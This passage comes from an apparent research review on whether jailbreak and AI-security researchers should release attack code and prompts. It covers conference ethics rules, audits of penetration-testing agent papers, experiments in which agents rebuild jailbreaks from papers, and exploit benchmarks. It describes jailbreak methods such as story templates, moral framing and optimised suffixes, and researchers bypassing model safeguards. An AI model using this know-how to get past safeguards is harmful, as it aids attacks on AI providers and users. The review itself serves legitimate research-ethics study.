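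A few conferences have wide influence because others borrow their rules. CCS refers authors to USENIX Security for details of the ethics analysis, and Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* takes or adapts its guidelines from S&P. An ambiguity in one conference's rules can therefore spread to several others.

### What a jailbreak author has to do

Suppose a team finds a universal jailbreak that works on a hosted chatbot. Its obligations depend heavily on where it submits the paper.

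| | Telling the developer | Discussing ethics | Providing attack code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Follow the owner's disclosure procedure | Compulsory checklist | Encouraged |
| ICML 2026 | No rule of its own; refers to the NeurIPS code | Discuss risks directly tied to the work | Not covered in its ethics guidance |
| ICLR 2027 | Tell the appropriate parties about problems | Optional statement | Encouraged |
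| USENIX Security 2026 | Before submission, or justify waiting | Compulsory appendix | At submission, or justify withholding |

At NeurIPS or ICLR, the team could describe its method and keep the code private with little risk of rejection for that reason alone. At USENIX Security, reviewers could reject the paper because the team shared too little or because its publication plans put users in danger. USENIX Security also accepts papers only on the condition that whatever authors supply at submission stays publicly available. A team that wants reviewers to see its attack without publishing it should therefore arrange restricted access from the start.

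The team may also have broken the chatbot's terms of service by attacking it. ICML lists terms of use as a legal compliance issue that reviewers can flag. USENIX Security accepts that breaking them can be appropriate if the authors considered the risks beforehand, and it lets authors leave some of their reasoning out of the paper.

Because of these differences, a team that doesn't want to release its code can submit to a machine-learning conference instead of arguing with security reviewers. If many teams do so, strict open-science rules will affect where attack papers appear more than what their authors release.

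### Checking evidence that stays private

MLCommons set its own release controls for its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues withhold the prompts, templates, code, each attack's detailed settings, and the procedures that turn an ordinary harmful request into a jailbreak. They consulted industry partners and other interested groups before deciding what to publish.

Maple and colleagues report that when they applied their attacks to 264 harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They implemented 12 attacks but left one out of the results because of a limitation in their automated judging. They also found that language models acting as judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Readers cannot rerun the tests, so only the auditors and researchers whom MLCommons authorises can check whether similar problems affected the other 11 attacks.

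These controls might not satisfy a reviewer at USENIX Security. Maple and colleagues took their attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community suggestions, so the reviewer could reasonably ask how much protection secrecy adds. The researchers could reply that a tested collection of working prompts is much easier to misuse than the same attacks scattered across many sources.

A recent proposal would create a formal way to check such evidence. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, are concerned with claims that a highly capable model is safe enough, for example because it refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts. Developers often keep the jailbreaks behind such a figure private, along with the rules for scoring the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to list each safety claim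 and assign it to one of three tiers:

- Public: the authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and can make the claim at full strength.
- Controlled: release would be risky, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The authors publish a summary and explain what they left out, and the claim has strong but qualified support.
- Restricted: even confidential review is not feasible. The authors can mention the result as background, but cannot use it to argue that a model is ready for release.

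The proposal discourages secrecy without banning it, because authors who show their evidence to nobody have to claim less. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, which should make authors less likely to call ordinary material dangerous to avoid releasing it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would phase in their proposal over three years. NeurIPS would first add five questions to its checklist. In the second year, it would test a panel on at most five papers per conference. The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from independent academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. Penalties and labels on accepted papers would follow in the third year. The panel is the hardest practical problem because NeurIPS currently lacks the secure infrastructure and legal agreements for it, and many of the few qualified experts have ties to the companies whose claims they would examine.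 The proposal would also exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the previous five years, which would shrink the pool further.

Companies might also avoid the rules by publishing their claims elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that if a company will not show its evidence even in confidence, readers should take that into account. This reply is most convincing for work that companies already submit to conferences, and less so for the reports they publish themselves when they release a model.

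Most jailbreak papers would fall outside the proposal, because an attack success rate is a test result, not a claim that a model is safe. The proposal would still cover any paper that tests certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Within jailbreak research, it would probably affect work on defences most. A developer that wanted to claim at NeurIPS that its safeguards were adequate would have to let somebody else inspect the attacks it had used to test them.

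### How authors respond to the rules

Detailed ethics rules are fairly new even in security research. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke and colleagues (2026) studied 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from USENIX Security, S&P, CCS and NDSS, and interviewed 10 senior and 10 junior researchers. USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention research ethics in a call for papers, with a single sentence in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and S&P and CCS in 2017.

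S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees linked this partly to a controversy over a paper S&P had accepted the year before, for which researchers had submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux operating system without its maintainers' consent. The committees usually see only papers that a reviewer has flagged, so an attack paper may never reach them if its reviewers concentrate on its technical merits. The committees advise the program chairs, who make the final decision.

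USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, which surprised many authors. The conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. This shows that a conference will enforce such a rule, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how much of the research was unethical.

More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them think about their work. But two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior interviewee warned that strict enforcement could lead authors to do the minimum, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse passwords. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences changed their guidelines from year to year. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds and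 another accepted.

The interviewees agreed that coordinated disclosure was crucial, but some wanted to allow exceptions, for example when a vendor had broken earlier embargoes. They generally thought conferences should reject important findings that researchers had obtained unethically, though one junior researcher wanted conferences to publish them so that more people could work on a remedy.

Hantke and colleagues also searched for ethics-related terms in papers from the four conferences. These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s. By 2024, before any of the conferences required an ethics section, they appeared in 22.3% of accepted papers. Changing attitudes may explain the increase, but so may growth in fields that have always discussed ethics, such as research with human participants.

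Twenty interviews cannot show how common any of these reactions are, and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part. The junior interviewees had also all published papers, so they were unlikely to include researchers who had abandoned a project or gone elsewhere because of the rules. Those researchers could give the best evidence of whether rules change which attacks people study.

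*Recognition Without Mitigation* predicts that the 2026 rules may do little to reduce misuse, because authors can meet most of them by describing who might be harmed and how. It suggests that conferences instead ask authors what concrete steps they have taken to prevent harm, and how much of the remaining harm they accept.

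## What published papers release and report

*Recognition Without Mitigation*, an audit by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito at TU Wien, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language-model agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. These agents choose and carry out the steps of an attack themselves, and anyone who obtains one can use it against a system without the owner's permission. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so they show what researchers released and reported when conferences required less.

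### How the audit worked

Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 papers it returned. They then checked 186 papers that cited either of two influential early ones, and added 19 preprints that the Scopus search had missed. To qualify, a paper had to present a working agent as its main contribution and report tests of it. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice and programs that only generate exploits. They had co-written five of the 54 papers.

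Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven criteria, drawn mainly from the 2026 conference rules and the Menlo Report, a US government guide to ethics in computing research. The criteria include whether a paper mentions misuse, weighs harms against benefits, advises defenders, and releases its code or prompts. Most criteria had three levels. For example, a general remark about dual use received partial credit, and a concrete example of misuse received full credit. Happe scored all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers again with the same instructions, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

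The audit measures what papers report, which may differ from what researchers did. A team that warned a developer but left this out of its paper would get the same score as a team that warned nobody.

### Many warnings, few safeguards

Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledge dual use, but only eight (15%) report a concrete mitigation. A mitigation counted as concrete if it involved reporting a flaw to the developer, restricting access to the code for safety reasons, or telling defenders how to stop language-model attackers in particular. Another ten papers offered only generic advice, such as ordinary ways to harden a system. Including them raises the share of papers with any mitigation to 33%.

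By contrast, 91% of papers described precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. These precautions prevent accidents during the research, but they don't prevent misuse by people who download the agent afterwards. Only four papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated whether the work should be released. The other 50 did not explain why the researchers thought publication was acceptable.

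Happe and Cito sorted the papers by what they released:

| Release decision | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed attack prompts but released no code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld the code or gated access, citing security | 4 | 7% |
| Did not say | 23 | 43% |

The 15% figure depends heavily on how one interprets the 23 silent papers. Happe and Cito don't count silence as a mitigation. They also calculated a deliberately generous alternative, which assumes that all 23 teams withheld their code to prevent misuse and also counts generic advice. By that measure, 70% of papers have some countermeasure. The true share of teams that took precautions could lie almost anywhere between 15% and 70%.

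Researchers on nine papers (17%) bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and three other teams chose a model with weaker safeguards. None of the nine papers mentions telling the model's developer about the bypass. Researchers on three other papers had contacted developers about dangerous abilities they had observed, and the only team to find new conventional vulnerabilities reported them. Happe and Cito infer that researchers in this field see a bypass as a byproduct of building an agent and don't consider it worth reporting. They trace the habit to the two early papers they used to start their citation search, one of which is their own.

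### Comparing papers that release with papers that don't

Happe and Cito also compared the 27 papers that released code or prompts with the 27 that released neither. The first group more often acknowledged dual use (70% against 44%) and more often offered some countermeasure, including generic advice (41% against 26%). At first sight, researchers who withhold code and prompts seem to think less about misuse.

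But the second group combines four teams that withheld on purpose with 23 that said nothing. Readers can separate the two using the published figures, because withholding was the only concrete countermeasure Happe and Cito found in this group.

| | Released code or prompts | Withheld for safety | Said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| Acknowledge dual use | 19 (70%) | 3 (75%) | 9 (39%) |
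| Offer any countermeasure | 11 (41%) | 4 (100%) | 3 (13%) |

When the silent papers are counted separately, teams that deliberately withheld their work acknowledge dual use about as often as teams that released theirs, so the silent papers account for the whole gap. The 100% in the bottom row is true by definition, because withholding for safety counts as a countermeasure.

Only four papers deliberately withheld material, far too few to show how researchers who do so behave. The original comparison is mostly between papers that released something and papers that never mentioned release. A team that writes little about ethics may also forget to say where its code is, or may never have planned to share it. The comparison therefore can't show whether deciding to withhold makes researchers more or less careful about other protections.

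### What carries over to jailbreak research

The 39% release rate for penetration-testing agents is weak evidence of how many working jailbreaks researchers publish. Rebuilding an agent without its code takes work, but many jailbreaks need no code.

The two fields also differ in whom researchers could warn. Most of these agents automate attacks defenders already know about, and 53 of the 54 papers reported no new vulnerability, so the researchers usually had no software vendor to notify. Jailbreak researchers nearly always know which company made the model, although that company may be unable to fix the flaw.

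The nine papers that bypassed safeguards are the closest match to jailbreak research, but they used the bypass as a means to something else. Someone whose main result is a jailbreak has more reason to think about telling the developer, and reviewers have more reason to ask about it. The audit shows that reporting bypasses had not become customary in a neighbouring field, but jailbreak researchers may report them more often.

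### How often code was available and worked

Missing code was common in machine-learning security long before chatbots had safeguards. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on machine learning in security, published at USENIX Security, S&P, CCS and NDSS between 2013 and 2022. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026), only 298 of these papers (40%) came with artifacts. Olszewski and colleagues could run 46% of these artifacts, and only 20% of the code they tested reproduced the published results.

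If both percentages apply to all 298 artifacts, about 137 ran and about 60 gave the right results, or roughly one reproducible artifact for every twelve papers. The sample was not limited to attack papers, but it gives a rough idea of what was normal. If an attack paper had no code in 2022, readers would have had little reason to suspect that the code was withheld for safety.

Conferences had set up committees to evaluate artifacts in an attempt to improve matters. *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) reports that Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in artifact availability after the committees began work. Artifacts that had passed evaluation worked more often than others, but this is weak evidence that the committees improved code, since evaluation was voluntary and researchers with tidy code were probably more willing to submit it.

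Released code can still be very useful when it is awkward to run. For a university course project, Tamim and colleagues repeated an attack that forges the hidden watermark some image generators put in their output. They used the original researchers' code and free computing time from an online service. Once they had fixed several software incompatibilities, they could run the attack in about five and a half minutes, and the watermark detector accepted five of their six forged images. They also used the code to study how the detector reaches its decisions.

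Newer counts cover security research as a whole. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) started with records of 2,268 papers from the same four conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 1,916 had a usable link to an artifact, and 1,388 had source code that could be analysed. These numbers don't directly give a release rate, because the records don't cover every paper the conferences published.

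Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, counted 1,154 papers at the four conferences in 2024. Rani and Rossow have code for 506 papers from that year, so at least roughly 44% came with code. That is slightly above the 40% for the earlier machine-learning papers, but the two figures cover different topics and define release differently. Both figures predate USENIX Security's open-science policy, which began in 2025. Rani and Rossow have code for 483 papers from 2025, but without a matching total, this count doesn't show whether the policy raised the rate.

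Researchers who release code have little chance of withdrawing it later. Rani and Rossow examined repositories on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found that other users had copied 71.1% of them at least once.

### What researchers say about deciding to publish

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also read the 1,154 papers to see how they discussed ethics. They found no discussion in 839, most of which presented theory, system designs or detection methods and reported no specific vulnerability. The other 315 (27%) did discuss ethics, a share fairly close to the 22.3% that Hantke and colleagues found by searching for ethics-related terms.

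Vulnerability disclosure was the most common topic, mentioned in 257 papers, while 159 discussed how to balance or reduce risks. Readers are therefore more likely to learn that researchers disclosed a vulnerability than why they thought publication was worth the risk.

Published papers contain little about research that was never published, so Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security and privacy researchers, some of whom had also served as reviewers or on ethics committees. Several had dropped ideas on ethical grounds. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but saw no ethical way to do it on a university network. Another had studied companies' questionable marketing claims and decided not to publish the findings because, although true, they would damage the companies.

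These cases show that ethical concerns change which problems researchers study, but in most cases the concern was harm from doing the research rather than from publishing it. An attack on a live network can disrupt it even if the results are never published, so permission to withhold the code would not have made such a project acceptable. Only the researcher with the marketing study clearly dropped a result because of what publishing it would do.

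Interviewees usually talked about publishing in terms of weighing harm against benefit. One said that releasing material can cause harm, but that researchers should also ask what good would come from understanding the problem. Another thought it might be unethical to refuse to do a little harm when the research would do a lot of good. Many relied on instinct or on what they had learned from supervisors and colleagues. An interviewee with industry experience thought academics were too cautious and companies far too careless.

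Reviewers disagreed about how to handle finished work with ethical problems. One wanted conferences to reject it immediately. Another wanted nearly everything published so that others could learn from the mistakes. A third pointed out that the harm has usually happened by then, and that rejected researchers can publish elsewhere. The reviewers agreed more that a paper should not appear if publishing it would itself cause the harm, for example by exposing confidential information. Jailbreak papers are a harder case because the details that help an attacker may also help a developer.

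Sri Ramulu and colleagues found in interviews that researchers had often thought about ethics more deeply than their papers showed, and they suggest that page limits and weak incentives may be partly responsible. This is a reason to be careful with audits of published papers, since a two-sentence ethics statement may follow months of discussion or none. The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues, and the study was not specifically about attacks on machine learning.

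### The reasons jailbreak researchers give

A handful of jailbreak papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in what they release, but so few papers can't show which approach is most common.

In the single-author study *ADVERSA*, Harry Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts that had broken the safeguards of three commercial chatbots, arguing that the exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. But Owiredu-Ashley released the system that writes such prompts, including a language model trained for the purpose. The model was needed because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in early tests. The trained model rarely refuses, so it may be more useful to an attacker than a few old prompts that developers could learn to block, although it succeeded in only four of 15 conversations.

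Owiredu-Ashley did not tell any of the three companies about the results before publication, considering this unnecessary because the pretexts were widely known and revealed no new technical flaw. This reasoning seems inconsistent with withholding the prompts. If their exact wording is useful enough to keep from attackers, it might also have been useful to the companies, and Owiredu-Ashley could have sent it to them privately. The *PAST2HARM* team, by contrast, did notify developers.

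*Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) describes a jailbreak that presents a harmful request as morally justified, and includes the instructions for the six language-model agents that carry it out. The researchers accept that people could misuse this, but argue that transparency raises awareness and pushes developers to build better safeguards. This is the usual argument for full disclosure. It explains why the public should eventually know about the flaw, but not why developers shouldn't know first, and the paper's ethics statement mentions no contact with them. The paper leaves developing defences to future work.

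The attack was public, but Khorramrouz and colleagues were more careful with the harmful prompts and answers they had collected. To avoid passing this material to outsiders, they did all the human checking of the results themselves. They acknowledge that this makes the evaluation look less independent and may have biased it towards the results they expected.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, put the artifact for their attack online and described the attack as a practical tool for testing model robustness. They also recommended a defence in which the model infers what a user really wants and checks it for harmful intent before answering. Such advice meets only the mild form of the defence-first norm.

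Rules about sharing code make almost no difference to some other jailbreak papers, because the published text leaves little to withhold. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dagger Behind Smile*, printed a reusable story template that can hold almost any harmful request, and reported an average attack success rate of about 89% across six models. They present jailbreak research as a way to understand language models and make them safer. The argument in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that secrecy adds little security would also apply to their template.

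## Experiments: how much protection withheld code gives

To test whether withholding code slows attackers, researchers can give AI agents a published paper and measure how well they rebuild the attack. If the same agents also try with the code, the difference in their results measures how much the code helps. This comparison avoids the bias that arises when authors withhold code for their riskier attacks.

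### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt from their papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into working programs. One agent reads the paper and writes a detailed specification, another writes the code, and a third compares the code with the specification line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. The researchers supplied a shared library for routine jobs, such as sending messages to a model and retrying after an error. On average, the library made up 82.5% of an attack's code, so only a small part was specific to the attack.

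The system rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, not counting the final test. The quickest took three minutes and the slowest 96. Fang and colleagues then tested each copy, using the original paper's target model, harmful requests and way of judging success as far as possible.

The agents could read the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks. The other eight, from seven papers, had no usable code, so the agents worked from the text alone. The averages below use the success rates listed for each attack.

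| What the agents had | Attacks | Published success | Rebuilt success | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 8 | 90.0% | 85.6% | −4.45 |
| Text and code | 22 | 81.8% | 83.8% | +1.97 |
| Whole set | 30 | 84.0% | 84.3% | +0.26 |

The text-only copies were therefore slightly weaker than the originals, but they still succeeded about 86% of the time. The worst of the eight fell 11.8 points short of its published figure, and the best exceeded its figure by two points. The tiny average gap across the whole set makes the copies look more exact than they were, because a typical copy was about six points above or below its published figure.

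The difference between the two groups is also weak evidence about the value of code. The text-only attacks had higher published success rates, which left them less room to improve. Three of the eight had originally relied on human judges. Fang and colleagues replaced those judges with a language model, and changing the judge can easily move a success rate by a few points.

Fang and colleagues gave the system another attempt whenever a copy fell more than 10 points short, and kept the new version if it did at least as well. This happened for six attacks, including two of the text-only ones, and cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. The extra attempt makes the averages look better, but an attacker could do the same thing, because anyone rebuilding an attack can check their copy against the published success rate.

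A copy could also match the published rate while working differently. To check, the researchers compared four copies with the original code by hand and found no changes to the core of any attack.

### The same attacks with and without code

Fang and colleagues ran the system on five attacks, once with only the paper and once with the original code as well. Average success was 66.5% with the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. The original papers reported an average of 77.0%.

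The table's text-only column is the result with code minus the reported gain. All figures are rounded, and their averages differ slightly from the reported averages.

| Attack | Published | Text only | With code | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABJ | 82% | 82% | 87% | 5 points |
| EquaCode | 87% | 91% | 96% | 5 points |
| SATA-ELP | 48% | 54% | 64% | 10 points |
| SATA-MLM | 68% | 53% | 88% | 35 points |
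| GTA | 100% | 51% | 100% | 49 points |

Code made little difference to EquaCode, which is mainly a prompt template, because a reader with the template has most of the attack. It made the most difference to GTA, a complicated procedure that runs over several turns of conversation. For three of the five attacks, the text-only copy did about as well as the original paper reported, or better. Withholding the code for those three would have given almost no protection against someone with a similar system. Withholding GTA's code would have roughly halved its success rate, but an attack that works on half of all requests is still dangerous.

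The code mostly supplied small details that the papers left out, such as default settings and the exact format of an answer, and rarely revealed a new mechanism. An attacker could find many of these details by trial and error, so withholding the code of a complicated attack probably delays a capable attacker without stopping them.

How long withholding code delays attackers depends on the AI system they use. Fang and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the specifications with a weaker one, Kimi-K2.5, and retested three attacks. GTA's success fell from 100% to 46%, even though the agents had its code, while a simple attack rebuilt from text alone rose slightly, from 79.2% to 82.0%. A strong model therefore seems necessary only for complicated attacks. The main experiments used models from late 2025, so withholding code would probably reduce newer agents' success by less.

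### What these tests leave out

Five attacks are too few to estimate how much code usually helps. Fang and colleagues chose some of them because the copies made with code had beaten the attacks' published results by the most, so the average gain of about 20 points is probably higher than usual. The experiment could also understate the benefit of code, because the agents' models may have seen some of the original code during training, which would make its absence matter less than it would for a new attack.

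In 28 of the 30 tests, the target was GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both older models. When the researchers ran all the rebuilt attacks against the newer GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%, compared with 74.5% against GPT-4o. Six attacks failed completely, but one succeeded 94% of the time. An attacker can therefore rebuild an old jailbreak accurately and find that it no longer works. This protects people, but the protection doesn't come from withholding the code.

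The experiments covered only text jailbreaks that need no access to a model's internal workings. Code for attacks that rely on long automated searches may be harder to replace.

The most important limit of these results is that the papers still contained their prompts, and the system copies prompt templates word for word. The results therefore apply to researchers who publish their prompts but withhold their code, not to Maple and colleagues, who withheld both for the MLCommons benchmark.

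### How to test withheld prompts and methods

Some recent papers would suit such a test. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), which describes an attack on AI agents, prints one example from each family of attack text. It withholds the complete templates until an embargo of at least 90 days ends, after which researchers who apply will receive them. It includes the full defence so that defenders do not have to wait. *FORGE* (2026), which covers planting misinformation for AI research assistants to find, includes only abstract versions of its templates and withholds the optimised attack material and the tools for making it.

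An experimenter could take attacks like these and give separate agents decreasing amounts of information: the paper and code, the paper without code, the paper without prompts, and a one-sentence description of the idea. Another group should be told only to break the target. Without that group, nobody could tell whether agents had rebuilt the published attack or found their own. Each version would need several runs, since the same agent may fail once and succeed the next time.

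The experiment would need attacks that are newer than the agents' training data and still work on current models. The original researchers would need to cooperate, because only they have the complete prompts to compare with the copies. It would also help to have people with little technical skill direct some of the agents, since withholding code is supposed to protect mainly against such people.

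### Exploits for known software flaws

Software researchers have already varied how much information agents get. They usually measure whether an agent can produce a proof of concept or an exploit. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, often by crashing the program, while an exploit uses the flaw to do something an attacker would want.

Public descriptions of a flaw are often enough to build a proof of concept. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) gave agents entries from the main public catalogue of software flaws and let them gather related material. The agents reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, about 51%, at an average cost of $2.77. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) reports success rates of 82.9% and 54.3% on two collections totalling 617 flaws.

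Agents can also produce a proof of concept without a description of the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that works from the corrected source code alone. With an older, cheap model, it succeeded for 58.4% of flaws, compared with 71.7% when it also had a detailed report, apparently with the same model. A newer model reached 85.3% without the report. Switching to the newer model thus raised success by about 27 percentage points, roughly twice the 13 points gained from the report. Anyone who withholds details for a long time has to expect improvements in AI to make up for the missing information.

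*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by giving agents only the compiled program from before and after a security update, without the source code. The best agent triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and produced a working exploit in 20, at an average cost of about $28 per task.

The researchers then gave the agent the updated program as well as the old one, which raised the number of exploits on 20 tasks from two to five. Adding a written description of the flaw did not help. On 50 tasks, the number of exploits fell from 12 to 10, a difference small enough to be chance. In this setting, a vendor that kept the description secret would have gained very little, because the agent could already tell from the update where to look. The developer of a hosted chatbot has an advantage because it can change its filters without giving anyone a copy to compare.

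*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more help. Each of its 898 tasks came with the program's source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. The agent had two hours to turn these into an exploit that ran code without permission. With the models' safeguards and the usual software defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). When the researchers reran the successful tasks with the software defences on, the totals fell to 45 and 21.

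Even with a detailed account of a flaw, the agents usually failed to produce an exploit. When a researcher describes a software flaw but withholds the exploit, recreating it therefore takes real work. A jailbreak template takes less work to recreate. The low success rates also reflect the time limit and the choice of model. Across all the runs in *ExploitGym* combined, including some that lasted six hours, agents solved 239 tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours.

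Some of the protection came from AI providers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before it had taken any action. An attacker would have to get past the filters, perhaps with a jailbreak, or use a model without them. The weaker models did badly. GLM-5.1 solved four of the 898 tasks, and in the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, Kimi K3 triggered 64 of 100 flaws but exploited none.

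### Whether agents repair as well as they attack

The value of withholding attack code depends on whether it delays attackers or defenders more, so it matters whether AI is better at attacking or at repairing. In October 2026, Heldt, Turk and colleagues compared the two in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They used five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions, including flaws they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The lack of published solutions made it harder for AI agents to succeed by remembering or looking up an answer.

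Agents received a score from 0 to 1 for attacking each flaw and another for repairing it. Averaged over seven AI systems, repair scores were higher in two environments, by 0.17 and 0.06, and attack scores were higher in the other three, by 0.19, 0.33 and 0.52. These differences don't directly measure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because a repair has to stop the attack and keep the program working, while an attack only has to succeed. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well, so the five environments are not a fair sample of software.

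The results varied just as much on 209 publicly disclosed flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. The older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, though the difference between those two counts may be due to chance. The newer model was much better at attacking but hardly better at repairing, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

Repairs that seemed to work often left the program open to other attacks. In 92 of 524 checks (about 18%) made after an agent's changes had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked, though some of these checks tested unfinished repairs. In a separate contest, agents took turns attacking and defending the same program, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This was a harsh test, because the attacker could read each repair before trying to beat it and also won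 if the repair broke the program. It still suggests that a developer who uses an AI agent to fix a reported flaw during an embargo should test the repair against new attacks before publication.

When Heldt and colleagues told agents where in the code to look, repair scores rose in three environments and stayed the same in two. This result modestly supports sending developers the full details of a flaw in private, even when the public gets only a summary.

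Heldt and colleagues withheld the private code, exploits and repairs while developers dealt with the flaws, and offered other researchers controlled access. Outsiders can recalculate the tables from the published scores, but they need permission to repeat the tests.

### Breaking defences and inventing new attacks

Until recently, agents could not make good use of attack papers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., March 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. The best agent broke 11 of 51 real defences (21%), while another broke 18 of 24 that had been rewritten as teaching exercises (75%). Giving the agents an earlier paper that explained how to attack a defence did not significantly improve their results, so withholding such a paper would have made little difference to them at the time.

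The real defences were harder to break partly because their code was messy or out of date. No agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of a common machine-learning library. People also had trouble running published code. After several hours of work on each paper, Carlini and colleagues could run the code from only 46 of 211 defence papers that had released it. In a separate test, Heye and colleagues found that an AI agent could set up 28% of the security artifacts that human experts had managed to run. Releasing code therefore helps attackers less than one might expect, and code rewritten from the paper may sometimes be easier to use than the original.

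Released code seems to help agents that invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) asked agents to develop better attacks on language models whose internals they could see. Some agents started with working code for 33 published attacks and the results of each. Others started with one attack and access to the internet. The researchers scored each new attack by how far it was from forcing a model to produce a chosen text, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full collection and 2.12 without it, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with it and 6.03 without it.

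The agents that had the collection mostly combined and adjusted existing ideas, but their attacks still beat all the ones they had started with. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, their best attack worked on 80% of test requests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier one. The experiment doesn't show how much the code helped apart from the results supplied with it, and the researchers did not specifically tell the agents with one attack to search for others. Still, it suggests that code released for one attack can contribute to later ones, which no test of copying a single paper would detect.

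This also matters to defenders. *Claudini*, which released all its code, recommends that any new defence should at least survive attacks developed by agents in this way. If researchers stopped releasing attack code, both uses would become harder, at least until someone rebuilt the collection from the papers. At the speed of *Jailbreak Foundry*, rebuilding 33 attacks would take less than 16 hours, but nobody has shown that agents can rebuild this type of attack that quickly.

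### What withholding can still protect

When a jailbreak paper prints its prompts, withholding the code now gives little protection against anyone with a capable agent. If the attack is a simple template, withholding the code probably delays them by less than an hour. The delay is longer for a complicated procedure, but it should shrink as agents improve.

Withholding code gives less protection against novices because an agent can supply much of the skill they lack. A novice still has to find the paper, run the agents and pay for them, but these steps are becoming easier. Fang and colleagues published their system and acknowledge that it could make known jailbreaks easier to misuse.

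Withholding the prompts and the important steps of the method as well as the code could give more protection, because an agent would have much less to copy. How much less is unknown, and an agent might still find its own attack. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the test systems, and in 69 of those cases it did not use the flaw it had been given.

Embargoing a paper gives more protection than withholding only its code, because an agent can't rebuild an attack from an unpublished paper. But agents that search for flaws make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw before the embargo ends, which is a reason to keep embargoes short and start repairs immediately. Gated access also remains useful for large collections of tested prompts, as long as the public paper doesn't explain how to recreate them.

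Because agents can rebuild attacks easily, withholding code also hinders defence research less. Defence designers can use agents to recreate the attacks they need for testing instead of waiting for the original code, but they have to check the copies carefully. A team that tested its defence against the text-only copy of GTA would have faced an attack about half as strong as the original, and could easily have concluded that its defence worked.

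## Case reports: attacks that were released, delayed or withheld

Experiments with agents measure how easily someone can rebuild an attack, but they don't show how developers and other researchers react when a real attack is disclosed. Five cases from 2023 to 2026 give some idea of those reactions, because the researchers made very different choices about what to release.

### Optimised suffixes: code released in 2023

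*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for a string of text that makes a language model much more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. Researchers usually call the attack GCG, after its search method, greedy coordinate gradient. Zou and colleagues ran the search on small models whose weights they could download, then tried the strings on commercial models. Trying several strings per request, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2.

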